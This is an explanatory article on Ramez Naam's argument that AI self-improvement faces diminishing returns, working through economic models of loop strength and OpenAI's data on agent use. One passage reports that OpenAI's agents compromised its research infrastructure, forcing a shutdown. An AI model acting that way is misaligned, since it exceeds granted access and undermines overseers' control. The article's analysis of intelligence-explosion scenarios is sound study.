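# Ramez Naam's case that AI self-improvement faces diminishing returns

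## Naam's two essays and the idea they dispute

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Many AI researchers and entrepreneurs expect the loop to accelerate, with each generation of AI building its successor faster than the last one did, until capabilities far exceed the human level within a year, or even within days. In autumn 2026 the American technologist and novelist Ramez Naam disputed that expectation in two long essays. He argues on economic grounds that each further improvement in AI costs more than the one before, and that on present evidence AI helps its own developers too little to outpace the rising cost.

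Naam worked at Microsoft for 13 years, leading teams on Outlook, Internet Explorer and Bing, and later wrote the *Nexus* trilogy of science fiction novels. He is not a pessimist about technology and forecast the boom in solar power and batteries early. The essays grew out of a long private debate about recursive self-improvement (RSI) with Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion. Smith persuaded Naam to write down his side. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) appeared on 27 September, and *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) followed on 19 October. Both ran on Naam's Substack newsletter and on Noahpinion.

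Smith introduced the first essay without taking a side. He wrote that Naam's case rests on many assumptions and that we can only wait to find out whether it is right. He also doubted that the answer matters much in practice, because he thinks AI is improving so fast that the systems of 2040 will "look godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion.

### From Good's argument to "RSI"

The idea that Naam disputes goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence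 far behind. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added the claim that each new generation would arrive sooner than the last.

Good's argument depends on a premise he did not state. The philosopher David Chalmers stated it in 2010 and called it the "proportionality thesis", a term that the economist Tom Cunningham includes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The thesis holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the thesis is false and each gain is only half the previous one. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor then designs a successor 5% more intelligent than itself, that successor manages 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but their total gain never exceeds about 21%.

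Naam disputed this premise in February 2014, in two guest posts for the blog of the novelist Charles Stross. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of one of them, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of the intelligence wanted. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19%, and no later generation would ever exceed twice the first AI's intelligence. Naam also pointed to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors. Those processors then run the software that designs the next ones. This loop helped drive decades of doublings in computing power, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant.

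The square in that calculation came by analogy from computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods slow down with the square of the problem's size. Nobody had measured how the difficulty of AI research grows, so the arithmetic showed how a takeoff could fail, but not whether it would. The writer William Hertling made a similar point that month in a friendly rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014). He compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a chain of probabilities that nobody knows well enough to multiply. Naam also thought in 2014 that companies had little incentive to work on strong AI, which now looks wrong. He returned to the argument from diminishing returns in 2026, this time with data.

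The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) spread through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, who used it in the 2000s for a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. It reached a much wider public in June 2026, when it "erupted on social media" after the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic's report reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and adds, "We are not there yet". Some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, however slight, and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Whitfill and Cunningham, two researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and their co-authors stopped using RSI as a technical term because of this confusion. Naam uses it in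 the loose sense, for AI improvements that feed into the next round of AI research. By that definition RSI is already happening, and the dispute is about how strong it is.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define separately:

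- **Full automation of AI research** becomes possible when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of computing power and all other outside inputs stop growing.
- **An intelligence explosion**, in the strict mathematical sense, means that AI capability goes to infinity in a finite time.

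A hypothetical laboratory shows the difference between automated research, accelerating progress and infinite growth in finite time. The laboratory has handed all its research to AI, and its stock of computers is fixed. Suppose its AI's capability doubles after 12 months, again after another 18, and again after another 27. Research is fully automated, but progress is slowing. Now suppose the doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12/n months. Progress accelerates forever, but capability is finite on every date because the total time needed grows without limit. The total stays finite only if the intervals shrink faster. If each is half the one before, as in 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. No physical machine could do this, and the infinity is a sign that the equations are being used outside the range where they apply.

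*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, describes a middle case that is easy to overlook, in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord finds that reaching infinity in finite time is harder than recent economic models imply, because the time for each trip around the feedback loop must fall rapidly towards zero. That condition is hard to meet as long as training a new model takes weeks or months.

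Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine able to design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues quote the line and name two ways the prediction can fail. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may stall because it lacks something that smarter AI does not supply, such as computing power for experiments. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) works through an extreme case, in which a machine does all of its own design work but its speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after a time T then grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

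Public discussion often confuses the claim that AI development will be automated with the claim that progress will then accelerate. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the headline "Intelligence explosion" over a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about automation, and it could prove right even if progress then slowed.

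The confusion can also make the sceptics' case look stronger than it is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that automated research will fit so much progress into a single year that AI will soon afterwards match the best human experts in every field. This forecast does not require progress to become infinite or accelerate forever. A temporary burst would be enough if it went far enough. Evidence that the loop cannot sustain itself is therefore strong evidence against an explosion but weaker evidence against Patel's forecast.

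### Elasticity and diminishing returns

Economists measure the strength of the loop with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If a café stays open 10% longer and sells 4% more coffee, the elasticity of its sales with respect to opening hours is about 0.4. At a constant elasticity of 0.4, doubling the hours would raise sales by about 32%.

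Diminishing returns means that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. Someone picking blackberries along a hedge might fill a bucket in the first hour but not in the second, because the ripe fruit within easy reach is gone. Research may work the same way if people find the easy improvements first.

In the self-improvement loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI speeds up research, and faster research leads to better algorithms. Each of these links has its own elasticity. If the product of the elasticities is above 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers, chips and money from outside. Weak returns at a single link can therefore matter a lot, because an elasticity of 0.2 at one link cuts the product of the others to a fifth.

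### The September essay

Naam is willing to grant that AI self-improvement could become fully autonomous, but he disputes that this would cause a runaway explosion. He argues that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

At the start of the October essay Naam boils the September one down to four findings:

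- Real AI research is harder than benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, suggest. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores had led people to expect.
- More AI activity brings much smaller gains in useful work. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher, for only 1.6 times as many experiments.
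- Keeping up the pace takes ever more resources. Both training a model and giving it longer to think run into steep diminishing returns, and Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* the present rate of progress.
- The software feedback loop, as far as anyone has measured it, does not yet look self-sustaining. The estimate of 5 to 10 times belongs here, and Naam calls the calibration behind it tentative.

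These findings bear on different parts of the argument. How often OpenAI's models need help is evidence about how close full automation is, and a better AI model could change that within months. It doesn't matter to someone who grants full automation, as Naam does for the sake of argument. The gap between tokens and experiments and the growing resources that progress requires are evidence of diminishing returns at particular steps in the loop. Only the last finding compares the whole loop with the threshold it would have to pass, so the thesis depends on that finding. It also relies more on modeling than the others do, and Naam takes the model from Cunningham and colleagues.

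### The October essay

The September essay did not rule out one way around diminishing returns. Software can be copied, so a company with enough chips could run millions or even billions of AI researchers at once, and their numbers might make up for a weak self-improvement loop. Teams of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were also in the news that autumn, partly because OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

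Naam replies that adding agents increases speed more than intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. A hundred agents can fix a hundred unrelated software bugs in little more time than one agent needs for a single bug, but on a problem too hard for any one of them, they may get hardly further than ten would. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink "incredibly quickly" and may stop altogether. He says these are among the steepest diminishing returns he has found in the loop. He also compares the measured gains with those assumed in studies that predict an explosion, and finds the measured ones far lower at 100 agents and orders of magnitude lower at a billion. The billion-agent comparison is an extrapolation, and he admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. He leaves open whether groups of agents can produce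 the conceptual breakthroughs that self-sustaining RSI might require.

The importance of the distinction between speed and intelligence depends on what AI research is like. Anthropic holds that "eureka!" moments such as the invention of the Transformer, the design underlying current language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, many agents may be able to do much of the work in parallel, and extra speed would lead to better models. Naam's argument is strongest if progress depends on a few hard problems that can't be divided among agents.

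### What Naam concedes

Naam accepts that "AI is already helping improve itself", and few would now deny it. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Naam also expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology", but he doubts there will be a sudden jump to incomprehensible superintelligence any time soon.

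He also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that he "could well be next". In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) has since compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies expected too much, and only slightly. These forecasts were about progress while investment and computing power were also growing, so the results do not show that the loop could sustain itself without that growth. But they are a good reason for caution about any part of Naam's case that relies on what models cannot yet do.

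Naam presents his conclusion as one that better data could overturn. The October essay ends with a list of measurements to watch and his predictions for a natural experiment that newly released Anthropic data makes possible. Whitfill and Cunningham, who helped write the paper his model comes from, also want AI companies to publish more. They call their own calibration "very loose", do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

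## How strong the loop must be, and how strong it looks

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper behind Naam's main figure, calculates how strong the self-improvement loop must be to sustain its own acceleration and gives a rough estimate of how strong it is now. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists at the newly formed Elasticity Institute, imply that the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger. Naam thinks it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Both results put the loop below the threshold, but a better estimate of a single input could close a 1.7-fold gap, while a tenfold gap would be much harder to close that way.

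### From the Jones model to a threshold

The economists start with Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. They apply it to algorithmic efficiency, written A, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the training computation. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

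In the Jones model, the pace of discovery depends on the amount of research labor, L, and on how far A has already come:

> yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder. Past discoveries can supply tools for new ones, but they also use up the easy finds, and β captures the net effect. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, every 1% rise in A lowers A's growth rate by about 0.5%.

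With a fixed number of researchers, there are three possible regimes:

- **If β is positive, progress fizzles out.** At 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 41% longer than the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 17 and 24.
- **If β is exactly zero, growth is exponential.** Every doubling takes 12 months. This is a knife edge, and any small change in β tips the model to one side or the other.
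- **If β is negative, progress accelerates by itself.** At −0.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6.

If β stayed at −0.5 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. The economists don't assume that the exponents stay constant, and they would consider even a temporary acceleration notable. In their equation, each discovery speeds up the next one immediately, which leaves out the training time that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats as a separate obstacle to infinite growth.

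Economists have found that β is clearly positive in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. A fixed team of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress.

Cunningham and colleagues then let AI contribute to research alongside people. A rise in A still makes the next discovery harder, but it also makes AI more capable, which speeds up discovery. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty. With β at 0.5, a 1% rise in A must improve AI enough to raise the pace of discovery by more than 0.5%. The loop strength is the extra help divided by the extra difficulty, so the acceleration sustains itself when the loop strength is above 1.

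To make this measurable, the economists combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into one quantity, research effort. They assume that a given amount of effort improves algorithms equally whether it comes from people or from AI. The history of human research can then help predict what AI research will achieve. With this assumption, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three factors:

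> return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is λ divided by β, so it is high if extra effort helps a lot (high λ) or discovery gets harder only slowly (low β). The other two factors are elasticities. One is the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in AI capability, and the other is the percentage gain in capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency.

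### Putting numbers on the links

The economists can estimate the return to research, λ/β, without knowing λ or β separately. When A grows at a steady rate, the boost from growing research effort (λ times the growth rate of effort) must equal the drag from growing difficulty (β times the growth rate of A). So λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. This method works only while progress is steady, and the economists don't expect it to hold if a strong feedback loop takes over.

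For A, the economists use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research effort is harder to observe because it mixes several inputs, so they average the growth rates of those inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. They reason that a company that spends well keeps buying each input until another dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys. Under that condition, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input.

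Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Both figures are close to threefold, so the weight given to each hardly matters. The economists found no data on how much companies spend on running AI models for research, and they assume it was still a small share of the total. Under that assumption, research effort triples each year too, and the return to research is about 1.

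They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Comparing models' ECI scores with their training computation gives a response of about 6.5, which means that doubling the computation adds about 4.5 ECI points and a tenfold increase adds about 15. The economists assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling the computation. They also find that the relationship is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, which suggests that the response doesn't fall as models improve.

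The 6.5 figure depends on the units chosen for capability. An elasticity compares percentage changes, but only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. The economists therefore define capability as e raised to the ECI score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. A different definition would change the 6.5, but an offsetting change in the response of research effort would leave the loop strength the same.

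Cunningham and colleagues have "almost no evidence" on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how large the response would have to be for the loop to reach the threshold. If the return to research is 1 and the capability response is 6.5, one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Two consecutive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, differ by one point, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from the first to the second had made its research about 15% more productive.

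They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the ECI scale than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey for the system card of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. A fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point.

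Multiplying the three factors gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59 (0.56 without rounding). For the loop to reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold instead of fourfold.

A loop strength of 0.59 is too low for self-sustaining acceleration, but its effect is still substantial. Suppose human researchers find an improvement that raises A by 1%. AI becomes slightly more capable, its contribution to research grows, and the extra research raises A by another 0.59%. The next round adds 0.34%, the one after that 0.2%, and so on, until the original 1% has grown to about 2.4%. As long as the supply of people, chips and money keeps growing, a loop of this strength would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

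If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam estimates, its strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the original 1% grows to only 1.1–1.25%. The size of the shortfall therefore matters even to someone who is sure the loop can't sustain itself.

### Why the true figure could be well below 9%, or above 15%

The economists consider the fourfold speed-up "very likely to be an overestimate". They chose it to show that the loop would fall short even if the figure were accurate. The 0.59 is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a best guess, and Naam's larger shortfall doesn't contradict it.

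Another reason to lower it is that the engineers were estimating how much faster AI made their own work, but research also needs chips for experiments, and AI doesn't multiply those. A 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that about a third of the cost of developing a model went to researchers' pay. If a fourfold speed-up applies only to that third, and everything else stays the same, total research effort rises about 1.6-fold. The gain per ECI point drops to about 3%, and the loop strength to 0.19.

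But 9% is an average over all 16 points, so the loop could be strong today if most of the gain is recent. The economists expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the first eight points after Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought no speed-up and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, the gain over those last eight would be about 19% per point. The loop would then already be above the threshold, with a strength of about 1.1. This is an extreme assumption, and the calculation takes the engineers' estimate at face value.

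The speed-up and the 16 points also match only loosely, because the engineers reported a fourfold gain at the time of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are counted up to Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models differ by several ECI points, the estimate per point changes.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop appears to be strengthening, and they don't rule out that it could soon sustain itself. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes a guess by METR that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Neither figure shows that the loop has passed the threshold, because a loop that strengthens from 0.2 to 0.5, still below the threshold, also speeds up progress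 as long as outside inputs keep growing.

The gain per point could also fall again. If a company has more ideas than chips to test them on, a smarter model mostly adds to the ideas waiting to be tested. Work can also pile up if AI handles every part of a project except one that still needs human judgment. How soon such bottlenecks arise depends on how easily one input can replace another. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this for researchers and the computing power used in experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

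### Where a factor of 5 to 10 could come from

There are published estimates for the return to research and the response to algorithmic efficiency, so Naam's larger shortfall most likely comes from the response of research effort to capability. The economists offer a second way to calculate that response, using spending instead of surveys, and with plausible inputs it gives almost exactly Naam's range. The calculation below is an illustration, not Naam's own.

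The economists first ask how many extra copies of an AI researcher a gain in ability is worth. They derive an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson on the trade-off between training a model for longer and letting it compute for longer when in use. With that exponent, one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. They then ask how much those copies would add to total research effort. If companies spend their money well, the answer is the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. Multiplying the exponent by this share shows how strongly research effort responds to capability.

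There are no public data on the share. If it were 10%, the response would be 0.015 to 0.03, compared with the 0.15 that the threshold requires. The loop strength would be 0.10 to 0.20, so the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers, which Naam uses in both essays, offer some support for the 10%. Tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments rose only 1.6-fold, or about 0.1% more experiments for each 1% more tokens. If experiments are a fair measure of research effort, this is the response one would expect from an input with a 10% share of spending. That assumption is very uncertain, since other things changed at OpenAI during the same period and an experiment in one month may be worth more than one in another.

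The survey can lead to the same range. Applying the engineers' fourfold speed-up only to the third of costs spent on researchers gave a loop strength of 0.19, a shortfall of about 5 times. If the true speed-up was twofold, the loop strength falls to 0.09 and the shortfall rises to about 11 times. Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable on the paper's model, though it is several times more pessimistic than the paper's headline figures. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same return to research and the same figure of 6.5.

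The spending method implies that, with an exponent of 0.3, running AI models would have to take up just over half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. With an exponent of 0.15, the loop could not sustain itself even if running models took up all research spending. If AI replaced every human researcher and took over the third of the budget that now goes on their pay, the loop strength would be between 0.33 and 0.65. This supports Naam's claim that diminishing returns would remain even if autonomous AIs did all the research and coding.

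The weakest part of this calculation is the exponent. The economists derived it several years ago by combining two studies that covered different tasks and different generations of models. It also rests on the assumption that enough copies of a weaker model can always make up for its lack of ability. If the weaker model can't solve a problem however many copies run, a gain in ability is worth much more than 35% extra copies. Naam argues in his October essay that many hard problems are like this. If he is right, the exponent should be higher, which would make the loop stronger, but his argument also implies that extra copies add less to research.

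The spending share is also questionable, because it equals the elasticity only if companies have already settled on the best mix of people, experiments and AI. A company whose use of AI for coding grows 100-fold in six months is probably still looking for that mix. Until it finds it, the share reflects managers' estimate of AI's value when they set the budget, which may have been too low or too high.

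### If algorithms improve faster than threefold a year

The return to research looks like the firmer part of the calculation, but the estimates behind it differ enough to change the answer. The table varies only the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year, the gain per ECI point at 9% and the capability response at 6.5.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Loop strength |
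|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 1.2 |

On these assumptions, the loop passes the threshold if algorithmic efficiency grows more than about 6.5-fold a year. Ho's tenfold estimate, published in February 2026, is well above that. At that rate, one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by only about 7% for the loop to pass. The economists estimate 9%, so changing this one input turns their negative result into a positive one.

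An estimate that covers all stages of training is better because the threefold figure leaves out gains made after pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from the training that follows. The figure for research effort includes the people and chips that produced those gains, so comparing the two figures makes the return to research look too low.

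Changing the growth rate to tenfold and leaving everything else alone is harder to defend. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a capability response of 6.5 implies a gain of about 17 ECI points a year. Anthropic's models improved somewhat more slowly than that, taking more than a year to gain 16 points. With tenfold growth in algorithmic efficiency, the implied gain is about 25 points a year, which is much too fast to match their record.

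This check is rough because Anthropic doesn't publish how much computing power it uses for training. If its training runs grew at the industry's usual rate, the capability response must be about 4 or less for tenfold growth in efficiency to fit the ECI scores. That brings the loop strength back below 1, to about 0.8.

The result also depends on the assumption that research effort triples. If effort grew more than about 3.8-fold a year, the loop would fall below the threshold even with tenfold growth in algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research computing that goes to coding models makes faster growth plausible for 2026. If running these models accounted for an average of 5% of research spending during those six months, their growth alone would have raised total research effort by about a quarter, on top of the growth in people and experiments. If algorithms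 had kept improving at the old rate, the return to research would then have dropped from 1 to about 0.73.

The 100-fold increase can therefore be evidence for or against a strong loop. It suggests that OpenAI finds AI increasingly valuable for research, but it also means that OpenAI is putting in much more effort, so progress would have to be correspondingly faster if the loop were strong. The steady-growth shortcut is least reliable when growth is unsteady, as it is here. The economists list a way to measure the return to research under these conditions as future work.

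The investment firm Paradigm has turned the models into a game and an explorer in which people can change the elasticities. Paradigm warns users of its *RSI Simulator* that the results depend heavily on the elasticities they choose, and it set the game's values for teaching, not forecasting.

### Doubts about the capability response

The 6.5 figure comes from differences in training computation, but the economists apply it to differences in algorithms. Two problems could make it too high. Newer models tend to have both more computation and better algorithms, so some of the gains attributed to computation in a simple comparison across models may have come from algorithms. Also, some algorithmic improvements work only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

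Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computation. Suppose a company has 100 units of training computation, and its capability equals that amount multiplied by either A, the quality of its algorithms, or 100, whichever is smaller. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. The capability response is then zero, so automated research cannot keep the loop going on a fixed stock of computers.

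They also caution against taking this case too literally. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers were building ever larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. The past record may therefore understate what AI could achieve with fixed computing power.

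### Loops and skills outside the calculation

Better algorithms can reduce the computing power needed to run models as well as to train them. A company can then get more AI work out of the same chips and use it for further research. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add this second loop to their model and show that it could push the total past 1 even if the main loop is below 1. With the main loop at 0.59, the second loop would have to add 0.41 for the total to reach 1.

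They think the loop is currently weak, because of an experiment that METR published in July 2026. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already worked on. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars of each run. People who had contributed to the project estimated that human labor cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the returns to human labor diminished much more slowly. NanoGPT is only one task, and agents have improved since July. A new model that kept finding improvements for longer would strengthen this loop directly. The calculation also holds computing power fixed, so it leaves out another loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips.

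ECI measures general ability, while the loop depends only on skills that are useful in AI research. Companies can train for those skills, since they can often easily check whether a program runs faster or a training run uses less computation. Research productivity could then rise quickly while general ability rose slowly, and the gain in productivity per ECI point would be larger than past experience suggests.

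The economists consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably also extend to mathematics and other kinds of programming, where answers are easy to check. Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without the rest of the economy doing the same if improvements in other skills depended on data that better algorithms can't supply. In that case, a loop strength above 1 would not by itself lead to the general superintelligence that Naam is arguing about. The economists add that a narrow system might discover a way of learning that works everywhere, such as one that needs far fewer examples, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

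Whitfill and Cunningham consider the effect of capability on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. They suggest two ways to measure it better. A company could randomly give some of its researchers a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much research the two groups complete. It could also publish what it spends on running AI for research, which would replace the assumed 10% with an actual figure. As of mid-September 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham had neither kind of data.

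## What heavier use of AI adds to research

OpenAI has published more detail than its rivals about how its own researchers use AI. Its figures bear on the most uncertain link in the loop, which is how research effort responds to better AI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) tracks how much researchers use coding agents, how much code they write and how many experiments they run. Naam takes his 124-fold rise in tokens and 1.6-fold rise in experiments from OpenAI's data.

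### From tokens to experiments

AI companies charge by the token, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one, so a token count roughly measures how much work people give to AI. A coding agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it reads files, writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again.

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, describes an OpenAI chart in which this figure stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 by June and climbs steeply from late July. If tokens rose in line with spending, a 124-fold increase ending at $600 a day would have started at about $5.

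AI use was very uneven. The top tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 worth a day, and Fortune (2026) reports that a few people were comfortable running many agents while most used them sparingly. Even so, agents across the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less total time than the humans worked. Use continued to grow after that. Epoch AI's Emberson fitted trend lines to the spending data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day.

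An experiment in AI research is usually a trial run. A researcher changes something about how a model learns, trains a model that way and measures whether it got better. To find the elasticity of experiments with respect to tokens, one divides the logarithms of the two increases:

> ln 1.6 / ln 124 = 0.47 / 4.82 ≈ 0.10

A 124-fold increase in tokens is almost seven doublings. At an elasticity of 0.10, each doubling brings about 7% more experiments, so seven doublings compound to about 1.6 times as many experiments.

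Naam treats this as a case of sharply diminishing returns. The two numbers alone don't establish that, because OpenAI's researchers started out using almost no AI. If AI accounted for only 0.5% of experiments at the start, and returns did not diminish, so that every later token added as much as the first, a 124-fold increase in tokens would still have raised the number of experiments by about 60%, which matches OpenAI's data. By August, another 1% of tokens would then have brought almost 0.4% more experiments.

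Later data count against this alternative. OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", on 18 November. Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the report's charts show token use up about tenfold since July, while experiments per researcher have almost leveled off. If every token still added as much as the first, experiments would have risen by roughly another 60% after August. Either the returns to tokens are diminishing, or something else is holding experiments back.

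Computing power could be the obstacle. An agent may write the code for ten experiments in an afternoon, but each experiment then needs chips, perhaps for days. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. It also notes that its supply has grown significantly since 2025, so extra chips may explain part of the 1.6-fold increase. If so, the true elasticity with respect to tokens is below 0.10.

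On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tight restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, fell sharply. Experiments per active experimenter still reached a record in August, but they might have risen further without the restrictions.

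The two figures also cover different people. OpenAI counts experiments per *active experimenter*, while its data on agent use cover the whole research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. If agents let a manager run their first experiment in years, the total number of experiments goes up, but the average per active experimenter may go down.

Many tokens go to work that adds no experiments. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents also did much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. An agent that catches a fault in an overnight run may save a week of computing time without adding an experiment.

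The largest gap in the comparison is that it doesn't measure the quality of the experiments. Researchers who spend less time fixing bugs may design better tests, and an agent can check their code before an expensive run begins. If researchers learned twice as much from each experiment in August as from one at the start, useful research rose 3.2-fold and the elasticity was about 0.24. If agents mainly made it easier to run trivial tests, the elasticity was below 0.10. OpenAI's count is consistent with either case.

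### How much help the agents need

Naam uses another part of OpenAI's data to argue that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest. He compares the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete for its researchers with the length expected from METR's *time horizon* measure.

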